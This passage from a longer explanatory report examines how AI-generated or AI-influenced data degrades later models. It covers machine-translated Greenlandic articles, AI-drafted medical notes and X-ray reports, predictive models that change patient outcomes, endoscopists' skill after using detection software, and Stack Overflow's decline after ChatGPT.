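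The contamination is well documented in this case, but the harm to later models is still a prediction. The committee wrote of a risk to the Greenlandic language and didn't claim that any translation system had got worse. To show such a decline, researchers would need to train two versions of a system, with and without the faulty articles, and have Greenlandic speakers compare the results. The closest evidence comes from other languages. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites a study that traced the unnatural, translation-like style of language models' output to translations in their training data. That style also occurs in good human translations, so it is a much milder fault than nonsense.

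Simard's results suggest that a very weak Greenlandic system could improve by learning from a better machine's output, but only if that output is mostly right. Unintelligible articles would give it nothing useful to imitate. If the faulty articles came from an earlier version of the same system, the new version would also have no better translator to learn from.

Closing the edition stops new errors from appearing, but it doesn't remove copies others have already made. The Slovak text in FineWeb2 comes from crawls between 2013 and 2024, and a similar collection of Greenlandic could still contain articles that the administrator deleted years ago. Developers would have to remove those articles from their own copies, and would need someone who reads Greenlandic to identify the wrong ones.

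A language with few speakers can avoid such an outcome. Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland, has a few hundred speakers, but its Wikipedia left the Incubator in 2020. According to Wikimedia Norge's *From the incubator to the world* (2020), seven or eight people had built it, and one of them had written something for it every day since February.

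## Hospital notes and X-ray reports written partly by AI

Many doctors now correct a machine's draft, as translators have done for years. An *AI scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the note that the doctor would otherwise type. Similar software drafts discharge summaries and X-ray reports. Other staff rely on these documents to treat the patient, and developers use them to train medical models.

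### How a draft becomes a record and then training data

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors at the University of California, Irvine, write notes with AI. The software transcribes the doctor's conversation with the patient and drafts sections of the note, such as the history of the illness and the treatment plan. The doctor edits these drafts in the hospital's record system, and the final version goes into the patient's file.

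*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a trial in which a junior radiologist revised an AI draft of the X-ray report, and a senior radiologist then corrected and finalised it. The juniors' reports averaged 4.36 for quality when they started from a draft and 4.12 when they didn't, so model-influenced data can be better than unaided work.

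Hospital records may become training data years after they are written. MIMIC, a widely used research collection, consists of records from a Boston hospital with the patients' names removed. Radiologists wrote its chest X-ray reports between 2011 and 2016, before language models could draft them. A similar collection from the 2020s would contain both reports that radiologists wrote themselves and reports that a language model drafted. Irvine's system and the one Huang and colleagues studied both kept each draft alongside the final note.

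### A chain of medical models without doctors

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens when medical models learn from one another's uncorrected output. They trained a model on real records and used it to generate a synthetic set. They then trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model only on that set and used it to generate the next one. They did this for four synthetic generations. Because each model started from the same point, repeated training of a single model can't explain the decline, though it might in Keisha and colleagues' experiment.

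One series used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and 790 varied clinical notes from a research collection called i2b2:

| Generation | Different words | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real notes) | 18,970 | 656 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 80.7 |
| 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 213.6 |
| 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440.5 |
| 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 786.6 |

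The range of medical terms shrank by 29% in the first synthetic generation, while the total vocabulary hardly changed. Medical terms made up a slightly larger share of the words than before, so a hospital that checked only whether its notes still sounded medical would have missed the loss.

Vocabulary size was even more misleading in a series with Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and 1,000 records of glaucoma patients. The number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456, but most of the new words were irrelevant to eye care, and terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. The researchers had used a setting that discourages a model from repeating words, which may have added some of the irrelevant ones.

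### Real X-rays with synthetic reports

An X-ray contains evidence about the patient that no earlier model has altered, which might make a model that writes reports from X-rays safer. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 9,781 chest X-rays. Every generation of the model saw the same real images, but from the first synthetic generation onwards it learned from reports that the previous model had written.

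The share of distinct reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, so nearly all patients received a report identical to someone else's. When a patient had an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, the rate at which reports mentioned it fell from over 80% to below 10%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for patients with a critical finding, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

The real images didn't prevent this because imitation training rewards the model for matching the reports, even when the reports are wrong. If the training reports contain the same reassuring sentences for healthy and diseased chests, the model gets the lowest penalty by writing those sentences whatever the image shows.

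Information about the patient didn't help a text model either. He et al. gave GPT-2 each patient's diagnoses and medicines and had it write discharge instructions. Useful advice, such as when to take a medicine or return to the clinic, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 instances per 1,000 words over the generations.

The researchers then measured how much work the models' output would leave for doctors. Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries, covering 25 patients and four generations, until each was fit for use. They didn't know which generation each summary came from. They changed 56.8% of the text in generation 1, 65.4% in generation 2, and an average of 87.6% in generations 3 and 4.

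In this part of the study, generation 1 had learned from real summaries, yet the physicians still had to change more than half of its text. This suggests that the model was weak even before any synthetic training.

### Real data, more data and filtering

He and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-2 models that wrote X-ray reports. They mixed real reports into every generation's training set, increased the number of synthetic reports, or filtered both kinds. The first model, trained only on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real text. These are the results after four generations:

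| Training data | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports each time | 211.5 |
| Synthetic reports increasing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Mixing in 25% real data prevented most of the damage to the text model. This is consistent with the *Nature* experiment, where 10% was enough to make the decline small. He and colleagues still recommend at least 50% to 75%, partly because of their results with synthetic X-ray images.

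More synthetic reports made the result worse, although larger samples slow collapse in the bell-curve example. The likely reason is that the models generated text at a temperature of 0.7 and never produced very improbable words. Generating more reports doesn't remove the resulting bias towards common phrases.

The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports. It hardly changed the perplexity but did more for synthetic X-ray images, where 25% real images with filtering came close to the quality of 50% without it. He and colleagues also report that filtering more than doubled the text model's vocabulary, from 43 words to 93. This is hard to interpret, because the model with no real data used 62 words.

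### What the experiment leaves out

The biggest difference from a hospital is that no doctor's corrections entered the training data. The main experiments also discarded all the earlier data, which few hospitals would do, and several models were small. The i2b2 series had only 632 notes for training. The X-ray model used beam search, which probably worsened the *Nature* result too. He et al. acknowledge that they sped up the process and that real contamination may be more gradual.

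Some of the paper's figures also conflict. An overall safety score falls by 70% in the text and by 55% in a caption. Detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis, while in another the share of reports that mention it rises from 34.2% to 95.2%. The false reassurance rates are reported consistently, but they are hard to reconcile with a statement that the last model called 95% of the images normal. These rates are better evidence that reassurance became less reliable than of exactly how often it was wrong.

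The physicians' edits suggest that a real loop would behave differently. If the hospital had trained the next model on the edited summaries, doctors would have written most of its training text by generation 3. He et al. argue that fluent but unsafe text can get past a hurried reviewer. That is plausible, but their study didn't test it, because the physicians were told to fix everything.

Models that learn from real reports are also much better than the late generations in these experiments. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes a large study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' own. They judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports missed something. If a hospital starts with such a model, quality would have to drop a lot to reach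 the level of those late generations, but its doctors may also have less reason to read each draft closely.

### How much doctors change before they sign

In ordinary use, doctors edit much less than the physicians in He and colleagues' study did. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month trial of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Among 960 notes with editing data, the median share of words changed was 9.0%, and doctors signed 14.9% of the notes without changing anything. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The doctors were volunteers, and the editing figures came from one of the vendor's own measures.

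Editing habits varied at Irvine too. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the vocabulary of their drafts: 175 were moderate editors, 28 were heavy editors, and four changed no vocabulary. A developer who wants more human input could favour the heavy editors' notes, but would then over-represent those clinicians' patients and specialties.

Light editing doesn't prove that a draft was good, because doctors may change more of the same draft when asked to meet a high standard. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital stays to meet a set standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text that other physicians had written.

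Doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study assessed 356 drafts and found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. They thought 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, some of them recorded with actors as patients. AI reviewers with strict instructions found at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Notes from two of the products described physical examinations during telephone consultations, where none could have happened.

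That rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer's instructions are. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer lenient instead of strict instructions, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that used such a reviewer to clean its archive would have to decide how strict to be, and a small change in the instructions could remove a large part of the training data.

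These error rates describe drafts, and the figures on editing don't show how many errors remain after a doctor signs. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice documentation, cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review reduced the share with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to catch, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Omissions were the most common error at Davis, and they also made the X-ray model in He and colleagues' study dangerous.

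Doctors add missing information to AI-drafted notes, which brings in new expert knowledge. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), they added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero.

The content of the edits matters more than their number. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages from Irvine. Forty per cent involved tests or procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses, with some passages in more than one category. One clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", a specific form that is hard to treat. Adding two words like this hardly affects the percentage of text changed, but it restores the kind of detail that models lose first.

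*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of an AI draft, they added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them. These edits also restore some doubt, which works against a low-temperature model's tendency to drop readings such as "possible hairline fracture".

When clinicians at Irvine edited the AI drafts, they cut the total number of clinical terms by 29.1%, but the number of different terms fell by only 2.2%, from 13,633 to 13,338. Cho and colleagues compared the final notes only with the drafts. The drafts could already have used a narrower range of terms than the same clinicians would have used unaided.

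These studies suggest that the rapid collapse in He and colleagues' experiment is unlikely where doctors edit the AI's drafts and hospitals keep old records. A slower loss is still possible, but nobody has yet tested for it by training successive models on signed notes. The best data for such a test would be the pairs of drafts and final notes that hospitals like Irvine already hold.

### Predictions that change the outcome

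Some medical models predict what will happen to a patient and learn from the actual outcome, so they don't need an expert to judge whether a prediction was right. But doctors respond to the predictions, and their responses can change the outcomes that later versions learn from.

Suppose a woman in intensive care has falling blood pressure and failing kidneys, and 40 of every 100 patients like her die under ordinary care. A model trained on past records puts her risk of death at 40% and alerts the doctors, who have asked for a warning whenever the risk exceeds 32%. They treat her more intensively and she survives. Her record now links dangerous signs with survival and may not show that she survived because of the warning.

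If the extra care prevents ten of the 40 deaths, the new records show 30 deaths per 100 such patients. A model retrained only on these records puts the next patient's risk at 30% and gives no warning, so that patient gets ordinary care and has a 40% chance of dying. Adding an equal number of old records raises the estimate to 35%, which still triggers a warning, but this only delays the problem because the estimate moves towards 30% as more treated patients enter the archive.

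In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this process with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions. They set a model to catch 90% of deaths and retrained it once after simulated use. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers varied how often a correct warning prevented a death and assumed that some patients whom the model had called safe would come to harm through neglect. The decline therefore reflects some harm from neglect as well as deaths prevented.

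A successful model can also make a different one worse. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths, so a later model for predicting death learns from patients who had the warning signs but lived. In the simulation, a mortality model built after hospitals had started using a kidney injury model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

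Wrong predictions can enter the record as well. Suppose the woman in intensive care would have survived with treatment, but the model predicts that she will die. If her doctors believe it and provide only comfort care, she may die, and her record will make the prediction look correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with about 31,000 intensive care patients. When doctors always trusted the model, it wrongly predicted more and more deaths as the researchers updated it. In one comparison, a model not updated since 1997 outperformed one updated every year.

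The model's AUROC stayed stable as these false alarms increased, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and a model can rank them correctly while predicting too many deaths. False alarms increased more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Retraining on only the latest year's data was one of the worst options, and keeping the older records helped. Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis.

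The obvious remedy is to train the next model without the patients whose care the earlier model influenced. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every patient whom the model had predicted would die worked almost as well as removing only the wrong records. In Vaid and colleagues' earlier version, neither leaving out the affected patients nor marking them for the new model fully restored its performance. For the woman in intensive care, excluding everyone who triggered a warning would leave the next model with no recent patients like her. To measure the risk under ordinary care again, the hospital would have to withhold some warnings, which would be hard to justify if the warnings save lives.

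Models that diagnose an existing condition avoid part of this problem, because treatment can't change what an X-ray has already shown. For models that predict the future, Vaid and colleagues recommend recording which predictions doctors acted on and when. If a hospital hasn't kept track of the model's warnings, no one can tell from its archive which survivors were never in danger and which the model helped save. In 2024, 71% of nonfederal US acute care hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems, according to figures cited by He and colleagues.

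## Endoscopists who worked with AI for months and then without it

Doctors who edit AI-written records can correct only the mistakes they notice. Most learned to notice mistakes before the software existed, but they now use it every day. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

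To find out whether doctors have lost skill from using AI, researchers have to measure how well they work without it once they are used to having it. Several groups have done this for colonoscopy, where software helps the doctor look for growths in the bowel.

### What the detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. The endoscopist looks mainly for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth, and the endoscopist decides what to do about it.

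The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly someone inspects the bowel. AI can raise the rate by pointing out tiny growths that are already on the screen, without making the search more thorough. A high rate may therefore mean less when the AI is on.

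The adenoma detection rate also depends on who the patients are, because it is the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds an adenoma, not the share of existing adenomas that the endoscopist finds. An endoscopist who examines more young people will find fewer adenomas even if their skill stays the same.

### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that started using detection software at the end of 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the software was on some days and off others. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for almost 28 years on average.

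The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give people time to get used to it.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

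Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before.

The endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, up from six. The additional growths they missed were therefore probably smaller or less conspicuous. This is somewhat reassuring for patients, but a model also needs examples of inconspicuous growths.

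Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who are used to prompts become less attentive without them. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when detection software was on. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and may put more effort into the rest, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel lining. This could be good for patients while the AI is on, but it is worse for the AI's developers, because endoscopists get less practice at the skill they need to find what the AI missed.

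### What else could have caused the fall

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, and the endoscopists' workload also rose. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Busier endoscopists may have withdrawn the camera faster. Withdrawal time can strongly affect detection, but the study has no data on it, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

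The results with AI are also odd. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points, yet the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients when using AI than they had before it was introduced. This could be chance, but it would also fit worse conditions for every examination, or a real loss of skill that AI only partly made up for. Budzyń and colleagues infer from this that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their unaided endoscopists had already become less attentive.

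A change in the patients' ages is a less convincing explanation. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and age matters a great deal: across both periods, endoscopists working without AI found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. But to lower the overall rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by

$$\frac{6.0}{35.6-14.8} \approx 0.29$$

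or 29 percentage points. The medians suggest that it went from a little over half to a little under half. The second group also included more men, who have more adenomas. Other differences are harder to rule out, since the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

The fall was largest at the centres that started with the highest rates. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* on the study takes this as a sign that the best performers are most at risk. It could equally be regression to the mean. One centre had a rate of 39.7% in its first 199 colonoscopies, and if luck contributed to that figure, the rate would probably have fallen even without AI. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility, and their reply to van de Sande and colleagues describes the study as hypothesis-generating.

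Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. If AI did cause the decline, a lapse in attention seems more likely than forgetting, and attention might recover quickly.

### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline over three years at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it, matched so that the patients were similar. Endoscopists whose detection rate had been at least 25% before AI arrived got better at finding adenomas without it. Those with lower rates showed no significant change in unaided examinations.

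This is good evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, although the study has weaknesses. People usually improve with three years' practice, and the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so it can't show whether the software helped or slowed their improvement. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, which also published the study, welcomes the result but notes that some of the researchers developed the software and that the study left out beginners.

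Henry and East also noticed that endoscopists in the Japanese data had found more large adenomas without AI, and that invasive cancer was more than twice as common among those findings. They suggest that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. In his *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura answers that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers also averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, so he thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

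The percentages in this exchange make the difference look bigger than it was. Okumura gives the cancer rates as 1.8% and 0.7%, but 31 cancers among 2,356 patients is 1.3%. The published figures fit better as shares of all adenomas found. AI adds many tiny adenomas to that total, which lowers the cancer percentage even if the number of cancers stays the same. Counted per patient, cancers were still almost twice as common without AI. Adenomas with severely abnormal cells showed little difference, with 79 found without AI and 72 with it.

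*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in total, and the researchers measured the share that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
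|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced group while it was on, but neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval rules out a fall as steep as the Polish one on this measure, but its lower end would still mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The measure also leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, which may account for much of the Polish loss.

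Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in study design could reconcile the two results. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using AI entirely.

If this is right, setting aside some cases for doctors to handle alone is a less reliable way to keep up a supply of fresh expert data. Endoscopists who switch the software off every Friday may still search that day as if it would alert them. Their records would contain no AI output, but the software could still have affected what they missed.

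### Trainees who start with AI

Experienced endoscopists can return to skills they developed without AI. In a letter published alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who learn to look for the boxes the software draws may never develop the search patterns of a good endoscopist. They want trainees to have regular sessions with the AI off.

Trainees can do much better with AI than without it. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, five trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of 33 colonoscopies with AI and 27.2% of 81 without it. A hospital that looked only at the first figure would think its trainees were excellent. But the gap doesn't show that AI held back their learning, since their unaided rate might have been the same if they had never used it.

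The most direct test so far suggests the opposite. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each of the six then did 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. Those trained with AI had a higher detection rate (35.5% against 30.3%) and found more of the flat growths called sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%). Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that checking so many alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to look carefully.

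The study had 6,000 patients but only three endoscopists in each group, so one unusually careful trainee could account for much of the difference. The researchers cite earlier work in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. The trainees may also have had different mentors. These mentors had presumably learned to search without AI and could teach that skill to trainees who were using AI. Nobody has yet studied trainees whose teachers also learned with AI.

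Some skills can disappear without harming patients. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery couldn't open an abdomen if something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The ability to detect growths without AI could also disappear harmlessly if the software became good enough. Until then, its developers need someone who can find the growths it misses, and that person must have learned to do more than check the boxes it draws.

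### Growths that nobody labels

When an endoscopist removes a growth, a laboratory examines the tissue. Like a biopsy after a suspicious scan, this corrects false alarms but not misses, because the laboratory only receives growths that the endoscopist noticed. In the archive, a stretch of bowel with a missed growth looks the same as a healthy one.

Whether a case gets a reliable label depends on an earlier decision, here the endoscopist's decision to remove tissue. Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem*. A developer who trains a new model on the archive will have well-checked examples of what endoscopists found, and will probably treat everything else as normal.

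A made-up example shows what happens when endoscopists become less attentive. Orzeszko and colleagues cite an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Suppose that 1,000 adenomas pass in front of the camera and the AI flags 800, all of which the endoscopist removes. An attentive endoscopist also finds 148 (74%) of the 200 that the AI missed, while one who has come to rely on the AI finds only half as many, or 74.

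| | Attentive endoscopist | Reliant endoscopist |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI and removed | 800 | 800 |
| Missed by the AI, found by the endoscopist | 148 | 74 |
| Missed by both | 52 | 126 |
| Total found | 948 | 874 |

The total falls by only 8%, but the number of corrections falls by half. Those corrections are the examples that could train the next model to detect adenomas that this one misses. The number of adenomas recorded in the archive as healthy bowel more than doubles, so the next model is also trained on more examples that lead it to miss them.

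The archive makes the AI look better as the endoscopist gets worse. The AI's true sensitivity, the share of all adenomas that it flags, is 80% in both columns. But a developer can count only the adenomas that somebody found. The AI flagged 800 of the 948 found with the attentive endoscopist, or 84%, and 800 of the 874 found with the reliant one, or 92%. If the endoscopist found nothing beyond what the AI flagged, the AI's measured sensitivity would be 100%.

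The example is optimistic in one respect, since growths that the AI misses are probably also harder than average for people to see. The assumption that relying on AI hurts most where the AI fails has some support from other fields. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, cites evidence that readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI was wrong or missed a cancer.

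A hospital can recover some of the missing labels by having a second endoscopist examine the same patient straight after the first. Researchers use this method to estimate how many adenomas endoscopists miss. Paired examinations are too burdensome for routine use, and a second endoscopist who relies on the same software may miss the same growths.

### Breast screening and the cancers that appear later

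Missed breast cancers are more likely to be discovered. A tumour that a radiologist overlooks on a mammogram may grow until the woman notices a lump, and her diagnosis then gives doctors a reason to recheck the earlier result. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that appears between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used interval cancers to judge AI in a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

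For every 1,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial's purpose was to check that AI didn't make things clearly worse, and it passed that test. Screening itself found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to figures that Sánchez cites. Together these numbers give the sensitivity of each method:

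$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55} \approx 80.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{5.0}{5.0+1.76} \approx 74\%$$

An archive of screening results alone would leave out the interval cancers in the denominators, and both methods would then appear to have found every cancer. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Colonoscopy has a similar check, since some patients develop bowel cancer after an examination that found nothing. These cases are much harder to learn from, because an adenoma can take many years to become a cancer and may have been behind a fold that the camera never showed. Radiologists, by contrast, can look at the same mammogram again once they know where the tumour was.

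Even so, interval cancers are imperfect labels. Some tumours grow so fast that they weren't visible at screening, and a model that learned to call those mammograms abnormal would be learning from noise. An expert therefore has to review each old image and judge whether anything was visible. There were also few interval cancers, roughly 80 in the AI group and 90 in the control group.

Budzyń and colleagues measured what endoscopists in Poland found without AI, and Gommers and colleagues compared two ways of screening in Sweden. Neither group retrained a model on the clinicians' work. The idea that models trained on such work would get worse is an inference from how the labels are produced, and nobody has tested it in either setting.

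The Swedish programme also affects the supply of labels, because AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Sánchez. If that figure counts readings, each mammogram had about 1.1 readers on average instead of two. When two radiologists read the same image independently and only one spots a cancer, the other's miss is discovered immediately, whereas a single reader's miss may not be discovered until the woman has symptoms.

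## Stack Overflow: programmers who stopped answering in public

Endoscopists and radiologists keep producing records whether or not they rely on AI, because patients need those records. Programmers, however, can solve a problem without recording how they did it. For more than a decade, many chose to record their solutions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, and AI developers trained language models on what they wrote. Most of that writing has stopped since late 2022.

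### How the site worked

Stack Overflow opened in 2008 and has around 23 million registered accounts. A programmer who is stuck posts a question, usually with the faulty code, and adds *tags* that name the language or library. Anybody can answer. Other users vote questions and answers up or down, and upvotes earn the author reputation points. Someone with 10,000 points has given answers that other developers repeatedly judged accurate and helpful, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026).

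A Stack Overflow page is in some ways better than a hospital record for training a model to imitate experts. It shows a problem, often several competing solutions, and a rough ranking of them, whereas a signed X-ray report gives one reading and no record of what colleagues thought of it. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that posts from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, were a core part of the training data for the last major models whose developers disclosed that data, including Meta's LLaMA. In 2024 OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow to use its content directly.

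### From 207,000 questions a month to about 1,000

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,000 |
| December 2025 | 3,862 |
| July 2026 | 1,304 |

The figures for 2014 and 2026 appear in Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), which took them from the company's public database. The December figure, 78% lower than a year earlier, comes from Briefly's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* By late October 2026 the site was getting fewer than 1,000 questions a month, according to Hermes (2026), in *The Ghost Town Graph*. (Hermes appears to be a bot, but the post links to a database query that anyone can run.)

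The decline began long before ChatGPT. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that questions and answers together fell from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Huxiu partly blames strict moderation, which from 2014 left nearly half of new users' questions closed or marked down. The site's success may also have contributed, since programmers who find an old answer don't need to ask again.

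The decline then became much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within six months the site was down to about 40,000 posts a week. Weekly posts had previously been falling by about 7,000 a year, and at that rate the same drop would have taken nearly three years. By May 2024 there were about 30,000 posts a week.

### How much of the fall was due to ChatGPT

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two of them, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, serve programmers in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics and Math Overflow, cover university- and research-level mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

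The researchers fitted this equation to the weekly number of posts on each site:

$$\log(\text{posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta\,T_{p,t}$$

Here $\alpha_p$ reflects the usual size of site $p$, and $\lambda_t$ reflects anything that affected all the sites in week $t$, such as a holiday. $T_{p,t}$ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures how far Stack Overflow diverged from the other sites after the release. The estimate was $-0.163$, an average fall of $1-e^{-0.163}$, or 15%, over the first six months. People took up ChatGPT gradually, and by the end of April 2023 the fall had reached about 25%.

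Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites were also using ChatGPT. But some of the 25% may be due to Stack Overflow's ban on answers written with ChatGPT. The ban came five days after ChatGPT's release, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in weekly data. *Unraveling the Impact* found that people posted fewer questions and answers after the ban, and that there were fewer first-time contributors. Answers also received more upvotes, so a developer looking for fresh expert data might think the ban worthwhile even if it reduced the number of posts.

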